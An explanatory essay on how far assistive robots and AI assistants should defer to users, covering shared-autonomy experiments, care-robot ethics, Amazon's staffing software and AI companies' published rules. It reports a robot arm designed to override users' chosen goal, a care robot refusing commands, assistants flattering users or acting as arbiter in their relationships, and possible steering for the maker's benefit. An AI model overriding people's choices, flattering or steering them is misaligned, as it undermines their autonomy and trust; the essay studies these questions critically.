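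The robot's share of control, s, ranges from 0 to 1. If s is 0.5 and the user pushes straight ahead while the robot plans to go left, the arm moves diagonally. Many systems raise s as the robot becomes more confident about the user's goal.

These systems usually assume that the user has chosen the right goal and only needs help reaching it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that this is often false. A user may grip an object where it will slip, or stack a heavy item on top of a fragile one. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) lists reasons people guide robots badly, such as not seeing the whole situation, having too much else to think about, and misunderstanding what the robot can do.

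A robot that detects a mistake like this could comply anyway or insist on the better goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed one that insists if the person is likely to change their mind and otherwise complies.

### Estimating who will give way

In the main example, a user steers the arm towards the left of two bottles. The robot has reason to prefer the right one, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot doesn't know for certain which bottle the user wants at any moment, or how readily they would switch.

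The robot uses the person's joystick movements to infer which of the two bottles they want. A push to the left makes the left bottle more likely, while a push straight ahead helps little because both bottles are in front. People also push the wrong way by accident, so the robot keeps a probability for each bottle instead of settling on one.

In the model, a user works out which bottle the robot is heading for from its recent moves, then switches to that bottle with probability α, their adaptability. The model treats α as fixed for the whole task and assumes that people react only to recent moves. In the experiment, the researchers used only the last move, because most people who changed their minds did so in response to what the robot had just done.

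The robot considers five possible values of α, the chance that the user will switch to the robot's direction. Suppose it starts by treating them as equally likely and then moves clearly to the right. If the user keeps pushing left, the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each value by 1 − α. If the user switches, it multiplies by α instead.

| What the user has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
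|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Held out once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Held out twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Held out three times | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Switched at the first step | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

After three refusals, the robot estimates the odds at nearly two to one that this user will never switch. The table covers the case where the robot knows which bottle the user wants. The full model has to estimate the goal and α together, because a push to the left could come from a stubborn user or a slip of the hand.

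### When insisting pays

The robot chooses its moves to maximize its expected score. In the experiment, it scored 11 points for reaching the bottle it treated as better and 10 for reaching the user's bottle. It lost 0.32 points for each step when it and the user were clearly heading for different bottles.

Without that penalty, the robot would always go to its own bottle, because the joystick only sends a request and the robot does all the moving. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a person and a robot carrying a table together. If the two pull in opposite directions with equal force, the table stays where it is, so the robot has to take the person's resistance into account. A joystick user can't physically hold the robot back, so the penalty has to take the place of that resistance.

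Complying from the start earns 10 points. Against a user who never yields, insisting for n steps earns 11 − 0.32n points. This is 10.04 after three steps and 9.72 after four, so insisting for more than three steps earns less than complying from the start.

Other users will yield sooner or later. If a user switches with probability α at each step and the path is long, the disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average, so the expected penalty is 0.32/α. Insisting then pays only if

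11 − 0.32/α > 10

which means that α has to be greater than 0.32.

| α | Average steps of disagreement | Expected score for insisting | Score for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 9.72 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10.36 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 10.57 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.68 | 10 |

This simplifies the full model, in which the robot starts out unsure about α, can give in partway, and values points slightly less the later they come. The penalty also depends on how obvious the disagreement is. A move straight ahead could lead to either bottle, so the penalty is about half that for a move to the right. As Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot uses this by first going straight, which commits it to neither bottle, and waiting to see whether the user follows or keeps pushing left.

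The length of the path also matters. With three steps or fewer to go, insisting is the better choice with everybody, including people who will never yield. The robot usually complies with stubborn people, but in the researchers' simulations, some users with an α of 0 still ended up at the robot's bottle because they had pushed straight ahead at first. By the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, it was already close to its own bottle and kept going.

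Nikolaidis and colleagues chose the scores, so the 0.32 doesn't measure how much anyone minds being contradicted. Whoever sets these values decides how much the user's wishes count, because the threshold for α is the penalty divided by the gain from the better goal. If the better bottle were worth 12 points, the threshold would fall to 0.16, and the robot could profitably insist for six steps against someone who never yields.

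### What happened with real users

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model on 51 people, who used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table with a robot arm. Each participant said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the "better" bottle. Participants did the task three times with one of three robots. The first always went for the better bottle, the second always helped people reach the bottle they wanted, and the third followed the model.

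Of the 16 people who used the robot that followed the model, 12 guided it to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last round. Only 2 of the 17 people with the compliant robot ever changed bottles, so the robot's behaviour must have caused most of the switching. In interviews, only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

People trusted this robot more than the one that always insisted, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. The compliant robot scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With groups this small, this result doesn't show that people trusted the two robots equally.

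The result suggests that a helper can push back without alienating people, but one bottle was better than the other only in the robot's scoring. Neither was actually too heavy or hard to reach. The experiment therefore shows that many people will give way to a robot when little is at stake, but it can't show that the robot made anyone better off. People might have resisted more if they had wanted the left bottle for a reason, such as being thirsty.

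No one gave the participants a reason to switch, either. The researchers had told those with the adaptive robot that it "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Someone who then saw the arm drift to the right could sensibly conclude that pushing left was a waste of effort, and yield without agreeing. A removal test would help distinguish yielding from agreement. The researchers could have given these participants a compliant robot for a fourth round and recorded which bottle they went for.

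The warning may also have affected the trust ratings. The researchers report giving it to people with the adaptive and compliant robots, but not to people whose robot always insisted. That group needed the warning most, and some of their distrust may have been surprise.

The model is also unfair in a way that wouldn't show up in the trust ratings, because the robot puts the most pressure on people who give way most easily. Someone who is tired, unsure of themselves or unable to hold the joystick steady could look adaptable, and would then get what they wanted less often than a more stubborn person with the same wishes.

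Insisting is easier to defend when the robot has information that the user lacks. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues argue that this will become more common, and that robots could then act as equal partners instead of assistants. They describe a related model in which the robot may fail on purpose so that the person learns what works, which would frustrate someone who just wants a drink. The robot could also tell the user that the left bottle is too heavy. They report that they have been adding spoken communication to the model, which would let the user weigh the reason before deciding whether to switch.

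### How much control people want to keep

The argument for insisting depends on people caring mostly about a good result. Studies of people with disabilities suggest that many also care about controlling the robot themselves. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them either to direct every movement and rotation of the gripper or to click on an object on a screen and have the arm fetch it.

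By the end, the two groups took about the same time, although the manual group had to put in much more effort. Its members had become faster with practice, which is the kind of gain assist-as-needed therapy robots are meant to protect. The automatic group had the easier job but wasn't more satisfied. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues on the same study, gives average satisfaction scores of 2.19 for manual control and 2.00 for automatic control, on a scale from −3 to 3.

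A difference that small between two groups of about five people could easily be due to chance, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. In the interviews, which are more informative, users said they could benefit from the automation but liked being in charge. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). If larger studies find the same pattern, people are more tolerant of extra clicks when they are in control than when the system is automatic.

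Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied a robot that feeds people. Ten people with limited movement ate fruit from its fork in a laboratory. In one mode, they chose how the fork should spear each piece, at what angle it should approach their mouth, and when. In each of three others, the robot made one of these decisions. Participants agreed that making all the choices took more effort than a fully automatic version they had tried earlier, but neither they nor eight others who watched the modes on video had a clear preference for handing a decision over. None of the differences between the modes was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people prefer to keep control either.

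In their comments, participants differed over which decisions to leave to the robot. One, who was paralysed from the upper neck down, wanted to give one command, control the speed, and have the robot decide everything else. Another preferred the robot to work on its own and ask what to do next only if it failed to pick something up.

Control over the robot is also different from independence. The participant who wanted to give a single command said, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important". A robot that makes nearly all the decisions would still let this person eat without a carer. Few people would want full manual control at every meal, because it can be very slow. Another participant, who had access to a robot arm with no automation, estimated that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes. The robot in the study took about a minute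 and a half.

Collier and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by having 24 people pick up objects with a robot arm while the robot's share of control varied from none to full. When the robot had more control, the arm took a shorter path, but people felt less in control of it. Participants could then set the robot's share with a dial. They kept it at or near half in 54% of trials, near full robot control in 20%, and at zero in 5%. However, the dial started at half, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't move it during the task, so many of these settings may reflect the default. The participants weren't recruited for having a disability, and Collier and colleagues warn that disabled people may feel differently about control.

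Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust the robot's help until it suited them. According to Collier and colleagues, these people chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. Because they had tried the more efficient setting first, their choice is fairly good evidence of a preference rather than a mistake.

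People may mind a robot acting alone less if they wrote its instructions. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using four household robots and rate on a five-point scale how much control they would feel they had. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimate of how much lower the rating was for each robot than for one that the user steers.

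| Robot | Drop in the sense of control |
|---|---|
| Acts alone, as the user taught it | 0.9 points |
| Acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.9 points |
| Moves under a professional's remote control | 2.0 points |

Participants wanted more control when the task was riskier, for example when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. This complicates the view that helpers should mainly step in when the stakes are high, since a care robot that refuses a dangerous command would override people when they most want to decide. But the robots were imaginary, and none of the participants was older than 34.

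### Help that nobody asked for

A robot can also take the initiative without challenging the person's goal. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built seven-layer towers of coloured bricks from memory. Each layer needed four bricks, one of which was always on the far side of the table. Participants built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot that fetched bricks or named the next colour when asked, and one with a robot that fetched the fourth brick unasked and flashed red when they made a mistake.

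People finished fastest when they worked alone, because they had to wait for the robot whenever it helped. But 67% liked the proactive robot best, 28% preferred the one that waited for a request, and only one person preferred to work alone. They found the task less physically demanding with the robot's help. A helper that considered only completion time would have judged most of these people's preferences to be mistaken.

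The people who wanted the robot to wait for a request said they wanted more control. In an earlier experiment by Jimmy Baraglia and colleagues, which Arreghini and colleagues recount, most people felt the same way, even though they worked best with a proactive robot. Arreghini and colleagues suggest that unasked help was more welcome in their own experiment because the task was harder. Another likely reason is that a hidden operator controlled their robot. A person is good at judging when somebody needs a brick, and a robot deciding for itself would sometimes bring the wrong one.

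The experiment also suggests that help can make people overconfident. Working alone, participants made 6 errors in total and thought they had made 12. With the robot that waited for requests, they made 10 and thought they had made 6. However, each condition had its own colour pattern, which was the same for every participant, so the pattern used with this robot may just have been harder to remember.

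Fetching a brick is much less intrusive than steering towards a different bottle, because the builder had already decided on the tower and the robot only saved them a walk. These results therefore support offering help with a goal the person has chosen, but they aren't evidence of how people would react to a robot that rearranged the tower.

### Leading until the person objects

A robot that carries furniture with someone may have to choose a route before it knows which one the person prefers. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, propose that the robot lead at first and hand over once the person has had enough. Their model tracks the person's "stubbornness", φ:

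φ = φ₀ × exp(g/η)

Here φ₀ is the starting level, g is the discomfort built up so far, and η is the person's tolerance. At each step, g grows by the probability that the person would prefer another route. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows for the rest of the task.

Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following it. They used the answers to estimate a tolerance of 5 for a sensitive person, 10.5 for a typical one and 15 for a patient one. If φ₀ is 0.2 and the robot is certain that the person disagrees, it gives way after about 8 steps with the sensitive person, 17 with the typical one and 24 with the patient one.

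In one simulation, the robot and the person preferred different gaps between the obstacles. The sensitive person took over early and went through their own gap. The typical person took over at step 42 and the patient person at step 66, but by then the robot had led them so far that its gap was the better choice from where they stood, even by their own standards. They went through it, and a combined measure of the team's distance and collision risk was 22% lower than if the person had led throughout.

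Mahmud and colleagues count this as a success, and it was one as measured by the team's cost. But the person agreed with the robot's route only because the robot had already taken them most of the way along it. As with Mary and her default health plan, later approval doesn't show that the steering was right. The method also works best with patient people, who end up further from their own route before they have a say. Nobody in the study carried anything, and real people might object much sooner if they were holding one end of a sofa.

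### Letting people feel the disagreement

Users may find it easier to accept or resist a robot's plan if they know what it is. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, built an arm that shows its plan through the way it moves. When the user steers in the direction the robot expects, the arm moves freely, and when they steer elsewhere, it becomes sluggish. The resistance depends on the angle θ between the user's direction and the robot's:

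resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos θ

Chen and colleagues set d₁ to 2 and let d₂ vary with the robot's confidence about the goal. If d₂ is 1, the resistance is 1 when the user and the robot agree, 2 when the user steers at a right angle to the robot's direction, and 3 when the user steers the opposite way. Once the robot is confident enough, it starts to pull gently towards the goal.

Twelve people used the arm to pick up objects from a desk. In some trials they kept to one object, and in others they had to switch objects partway or go back and forth. With the resistance, they finished faster, and their commands differed less from the robot's. Ordinary shared autonomy, which gave no such signal, didn't reduce disagreement compared with no help, and increased it when people went back and forth. Ten of the twelve preferred the version with resistance, although nine of them had a background in robotics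 and may have been unusually good at interpreting a machine's behaviour.

This robot was trying to serve the user's own goal, so the study doesn't show that people would welcome resistance from a robot that steered towards a different bottle. The arm also resisted moving towards positions that would make it hard to control. Users can't easily predict these positions, so the robot was acting on information they lacked, which is a better reason to push back than its scoring of two identical bottles.

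People welcome resistance much less when the robot has misunderstood what they want. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared several kinds of shared autonomy, and 11 of 12 users preferred the one that was best at inferring their goals. Users complained that one of the other methods "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, warns that systems that often override people without clear justification can frustrate them and lose their trust.

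People also change their minds partway through a task, and a robot that mistakes this for an error will resist when it should adapt. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a probability for each goal the person might have. When the person does something that doesn't fit its current estimate, the robot treats this as a possible change of goal and adjusts its help. It also steers towards places where the person's next move will reveal what they want. The bottle robot explores in a similar way when it starts by going straight, but it does so partly to find out whether the person will go along with its plan.

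A robot in the two-bottle task could combine several of these methods. As the user pushed left, it could stiffen slightly and say that the left bottle might be too heavy to lift. If the user kept pushing left, it could go left and grip the bottle carefully, since the worst likely result is that the arm fails to lift it and the user has to choose again.

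## Who decides: the user, the carer, the employer or the maker

If a robot arm drops a bottle that was too heavy for it, the user loses a drink and somebody else may have to mop the floor. Many inefficient habits also make work for other people. A typist who centres titles with the space bar loses only a few seconds, but if a colleague later changes the font, the titles shift and the colleague has to fix each one. A colleague who asks the typist to stop isn't being paternalistic, because the request is for the colleague's own benefit.

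This argument doesn't depend on knowing what is good for the typist, so Mill's and Shiffrin's objections don't apply. It doesn't settle who should correct the habit, or whether anyone needs to. An assistant could, for example, replace the spaces in the copy it sends to the colleague, which would solve the colleague's problem without changing how the typist works.

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) describes a fictional woman, Nina, who has been rude and impatient since a stroke. Two cleaners have refused to work for her, and her daughter dreads visiting. Her care robot won't help until she says please. Most people who discussed the story disapproved of this, which they saw as an attempt to change what Nina was like. The cleaners and the daughter had good reason to complain and could stay away, but a robot has no feelings to hurt, and Nina depends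 on its help.

### Older people at home

Nina's story comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called the Care-O-bot for older people living alone. The robot can fetch things, give reminders and call for help after a fall. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) proposes six values for the robot's designers: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness.

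They put autonomy first, normally even above safety. They define autonomy as setting your own goals and choosing how to pursue them, and independence as being able to do so without other people's permission, help or money. The two can conflict. Someone who sends the robot for every drink is making their own choice, but may gradually lose the ability to walk to the kitchen.

Sorell and Draper's main argument is that older adults deserve the same treatment as younger ones. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but few people would say that this lets her choose his friends. Sorell and Draper think the same holds for someone who is frail or a little forgetful. If an older person would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, they should be able to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame.

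Safety comes first only when someone's life or physical well-being is seriously at risk. For instance, the robot should refuse an order to drop its user off a balcony, because it couldn't tell whether the person was fit to make that decision. Somebody still has to decide which harms are serious, and a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. Sorell and Draper want a high threshold, because a low one would leave older people with very little to decide.

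Draper and Sorell's team held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK to see whether other people agreed. Older people, the relatives and friends who cared for them, and professional carers met in separate groups to discuss four stories. In one, 75-year-old Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Once, he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the site where he plays poker for money, but Louis objects to both.

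All three groups preferred to settle such disputes by talking, but they differed over what should happen if that failed.

| Group | Preferred approach | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | Compromise, such as a short trial | The older person's wishes should usually prevail |
| Relatives and friends | Persuasion | They might have to give in |
| Professional carers | Negotiation | They couldn't force anyone, but were less willing to make concessions |

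One professional would have told Louis that fall alerts were "the bare minimum" if he wanted support at home. An agreement reached that way is weak evidence of what Louis wants, because the other side can withdraw his care. But the professionals also had to consider their other clients, since extra time with one makes them late for the next.

In every group, most people thought the robot should call for help after a fall whatever Louis wanted. Many would have given him time to get up first, and one suggested ten minutes. Participants were much less sympathetic to his family about his gambling, even if it reduced their inheritance. So they counted the work of looking after Louis as a burden on his family, but not the loss of money the family hoped to inherit.

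Draper and Sorell concluded that safety may matter more than they had thought. However, the participants were giving opinions about invented stories, and more than half of them were carers with an interest in the answer. The view about falls is more convincing than the rest because the older people shared it.

### A robot that refuses to fetch a drink

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, examine what the same groups said about Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. Moving around would help the ulcers heal. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back, but Marie finds walking uncomfortable and sends the robot alone. The researchers asked whether the robot should ever refuse to go.

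The older participants mostly thought that Marie should stay in charge. As one put it, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Some also feared that she would become dehydrated, as did several relatives. The robot would therefore have to give in eventually, and once Marie knew that, she could wait. Professionals worried more about clients who see no reason to do anything themselves when somebody else is there to do it.

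Relatives and professionals raised the long-term loss of independence, but the older people didn't. The discussions followed no fixed questionnaire, so the older people may still care about it. The person with the most to lose may simply not think of it unprompted. If so, a helper should mention it, even if it then fetches the drink.

All the groups liked reminders to take medicine, as long as they didn't become a nuisance. Relatives and professionals expected older people to be stubborn and suspicious of technology, but the older participants were fairly open to the robot. A carer who expects stubbornness may stop asking for reasons. In Draper and Sorell's example, offering to join someone on a walk helps if they are afraid of tripping, but not if they dislike walking in the rain.

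Many participants thought Marie should cooperate because she must have agreed to have the robot. Draper and Sorell propose making such an agreement explicit. People would learn what the robot can do, choose the functions they want and find out how to refuse them. They might live with the robot for a trial period and then without it. If they kept ignoring the agreement, someone would discuss with them whether to take the robot away.

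This procedure is sensible, but it depends on people having a real choice. One relative suggested that users sign up to the robot "instead of going into a care home". Someone who would otherwise have to leave home might agree to almost any terms.

Correcting a habit also requires information about it. Marie falsely tells her nurse that she is moving around more, and the robot's records could reveal this. Some carers wanted to see such records. Draper and Sorell would require Marie's consent to share them, because patients without a robot are free to mislead their nurses.

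### When someone can no longer decide alone

Sorell and Draper's ranking covers only people who can make their own decisions. Many participants thought a person's choices should count for less once their mental abilities were declining, especially if a choice was dangerous or needed a reluctant carer's help.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves and treats capacity as specific to each decision, so a person may be able to choose when to bathe but not whether to sell their house. An unwise choice isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity, and neither is a slow or odd way of making tea. Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests, take account of their past and present wishes, and consider less restrictive options.

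When someone loses mental capacity, it becomes easier to justify overriding a dangerous habit, such as leaving the gas on, but there can also be more reason to accommodate a harmless one. Someone with dementia may still manage a morning routine they have followed for 40 years, yet be unable to learn a quicker one. The routine may also be some of the best remaining evidence of how they like to live.

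A robot that sees someone struggling can't tell whether they lack capacity or just slept badly. It could report a change to a person the user has named, but people with the proper legal authority should decide whether it may start overriding the user's orders.

### Whose efficiency counts at work

When an employer uses software to correct a packer's method, the correction usually serves the employer's goals, so it isn't paternalistic. The employer pays for the packer's time and has a much better claim to direct it than a software company has to direct its customers. But the employer can't then justify the correction as good for the packer. If the packer packs 10% more parcels with the new method for the same pay, they gain only if the work becomes easier or safer.

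People who take a packing job agree to follow reasonable instructions about packing, but it is harder to say that they have agreed to a standard nobody has explained. Fairwork (2024), a project that studies working conditions, describes Aleah, an Amazon worker who doesn't really know how the company calculates her "rate". She knows only that she has to work at an acceptable pace to avoid coaching and possible discipline. She can't easily tell which of her habits are slow by Amazon's measure, let alone argue that the measure leaves something out.

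Workers don't agree to every level of risk by taking a job. The US Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour issues, reported that Amazon sets time limits for tasks, tracks workers daily and disciplines those who are too slow. Its interim report used Amazon's data to show that the company's rate of recordable injuries during the 2019 Prime Day sale was over 10 per 100 workers, more than double the industry average. Amazon called that report one-sided. The figures are old and don't prove that speed caused the injuries, but they suggest why a worker might have good reason to keep a slower method.

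Other habits are hardly the employer's business. If two packing methods are equally fast and safe, the employer has little reason to correct the packer, just as the experimenters had little reason to correct the students who kept working down the columns.

### Amazon's staffing software

An employer may want to correct managers' habits too. In July 2026, several websites reported that Amazon's warehouse managers were bypassing software that decides where staff should work, and that the company planned to make them comply. The reports all trace back to Business Insider, which had seen internal documents and messages. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which covers an earlier Business Insider story, explains that the software checks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to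 busier ones.

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that Amazon warehouse managers ignored an algorithm's recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. According to an internal document, good recommendations weren't enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes another internal document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

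The documents therefore describe a plan but don't show that Amazon has carried it out. The company told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a few American sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the quotes came from an early planning document.

The managers seem to have had mixed reasons, much like the packers who switched boxes. Some said the software cut staff after a brief lull or pulled people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was better at one job than a small woman of 67. That is useful knowledge if the manager has watched them both work, but it could also be prejudice based only on age and size. Other managers wanted to protect their own area's output, and the documents mention overstaffing and hidden hours. Hoarding staff harms the rest of the warehouse, so Amazon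 can justify correcting it without claiming to act for the managers' own good.

According to one document, Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. This is partly right, because when managers override it, nobody finds out what its advice would have achieved. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that the overrides seemed to make the system harder to improve. But Amazon could require compliance on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, as Alibaba did with its packing instructions. It could still let managers refuse in an emergency and record why. If it enforced the advice everywhere, it would lose both the comparison and the managers' reasons.

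The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, which Amazon disputes. That is about $28 an hour, close to what it might cost to employ someone, so most of the savings would probably come from paying less in wages. Some workers may lose hours whether the company follows the software or the manager.

### What AI companies tell their assistants to do

A general assistant has neither a carer's duties nor an employer's authority, so its maker has to decide how far it may push back. Anthropic has published rules on this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train its Claude models. OpenAI has published its own in its Model Spec, which it last revised in October 2026.

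Askell and colleagues say that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. When a legal activity endangers only the person doing it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy, a position close to Mill's.

According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revised Model Spec for OpenAI's models centres on five values: staying true to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and showing care. Supporting agency and showing care can conflict when somebody has a bad habit. In editions from 2025, OpenAI told its models to push back politely on requests that went against a user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's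 *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update in August clarified how to respond to false or unsupported premises, which matters when a habit is based on a mistaken belief.

Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can supply it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills. In its 2025 rules on reliance, OpenAI focused more on loneliness and warned against encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on the assistant.

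The test of reflection fits the third view well, because it protects the abilities that people want to keep and lets them give up the rest. But an assistant can't observe what someone would think on reflection, so it has to guess, and the answer may depend on when you ask, as with Joe and his cake. A stated wish, like that of the programmer who wanted to learn, is safer evidence than such a guess.

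Assistants don't always follow these rules. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and say OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it. In Yang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely wrote the executive's message, although Anthropic's rules favour respecting such decisions.

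A company that builds a service on Claude may restrict what Claude does for staff or customers, but Anthropic says the company may not use Claude against their basic interests. An employer could therefore have Claude teach the approved packing method, but could not have it deceive packers about the risks.

### When people ask an assistant to judge their lives

Many people want an assistant to tell them how to live. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, or hand over moral judgements or decisions that depended on their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

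| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk from handing over moral judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe risk from handing over decisions and actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
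| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about health and wellness | About 5% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In the conversations about moral judgements, Claude often acted as an arbiter, calling people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. The users had nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely disputed it. The 8% figure covers all three kinds of risk, so Claude acted as an arbiter in a smaller share of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

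Small percentages can still mean a lot of people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. But the rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which isn't a demanding test on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they probably missed people who regretted something later.

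Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By that definition, someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. This is partly why software help was bound to score low on disempowerment. The distinction is still useful, because an assistant can be much freer with advice about slow methods, such as how someone sets column widths, than about whether to leave a husband.

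### What the maker stands to gain

Users gave the risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. They rated conversations well below average, though, when they showed signs of having acted against their values. People seem to like being told what to do until it goes wrong, so a company that trains its models on immediate approval may teach them to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

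Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change the share of disempowering ones, so this kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't solve it.

An assistant that flatters its users tends to leave their bad habits alone, but its maker can also profit from changing them. An assistant that notices somebody setting column widths by hand could teach them the two commands for it or offer to set the widths every time. Teaching takes a minute and makes the assistant less necessary, while the standing offer gives the person a reason to keep paying. The assistant could also suggest moving to a spreadsheet program that its maker sells. Any of these might be faster than the user's current method, so the user can't easily tell whether the advice serves them or the company.

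There is stronger evidence for flattery than for steering, partly because steering is harder to detect. Outside testers could look for steering by giving an assistant tasks that a rival's free program does better and counting how often the assistant says so. They could also tell the assistant they want to learn a skill and see whether it teaches them or keeps offering to do the work.

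## How sure a helper must be before it speaks up or overrides

Suppose an accountant ends every month by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet into another, although a formula could do it. She may not know about the formula, or she may copy by hand because that is when she notices errors. An assistant that has watched her for a few months can estimate how likely the habit is to be a mistake, but it can't be certain. Its designers therefore need a rule for how sure it has to be before it says or does anything.

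### Weighing the gain against the loss

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for when to act in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read people's email and offered to put meetings in their calendars. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want this help. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment.

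Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may act or not, and the user may want it to or not. The same reasoning works for habits. Let G be how much better off the person is if the helper intervenes and the habit is a mistake, and let L be how much worse off they are if it intervenes and the habit isn't one. If p is the probability of a mistake, then

expected benefit of intervening = p × G − (1 − p) × L

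This is greater than zero, and intervening is better than doing nothing, when

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose the formula would save the accountant 40 minutes over the next year. If the assistant mentions it, she has a one-in-four chance of ignoring the message, so the average gain (G) is 30 minutes. If she had a good reason to copy by hand, she wastes 10 minutes (L) trying the formula. The assistant should therefore mention the formula if it is more than 25% sure that the habit is a mistake.

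The assistant could also override her and put the formula in itself. She can't ignore that, so G is 40. But if she was checking the figures as she copied them, she would have to work out what changed and check everything again. That would take two hours, so L is 120, and the assistant has to be more than 75% sure.

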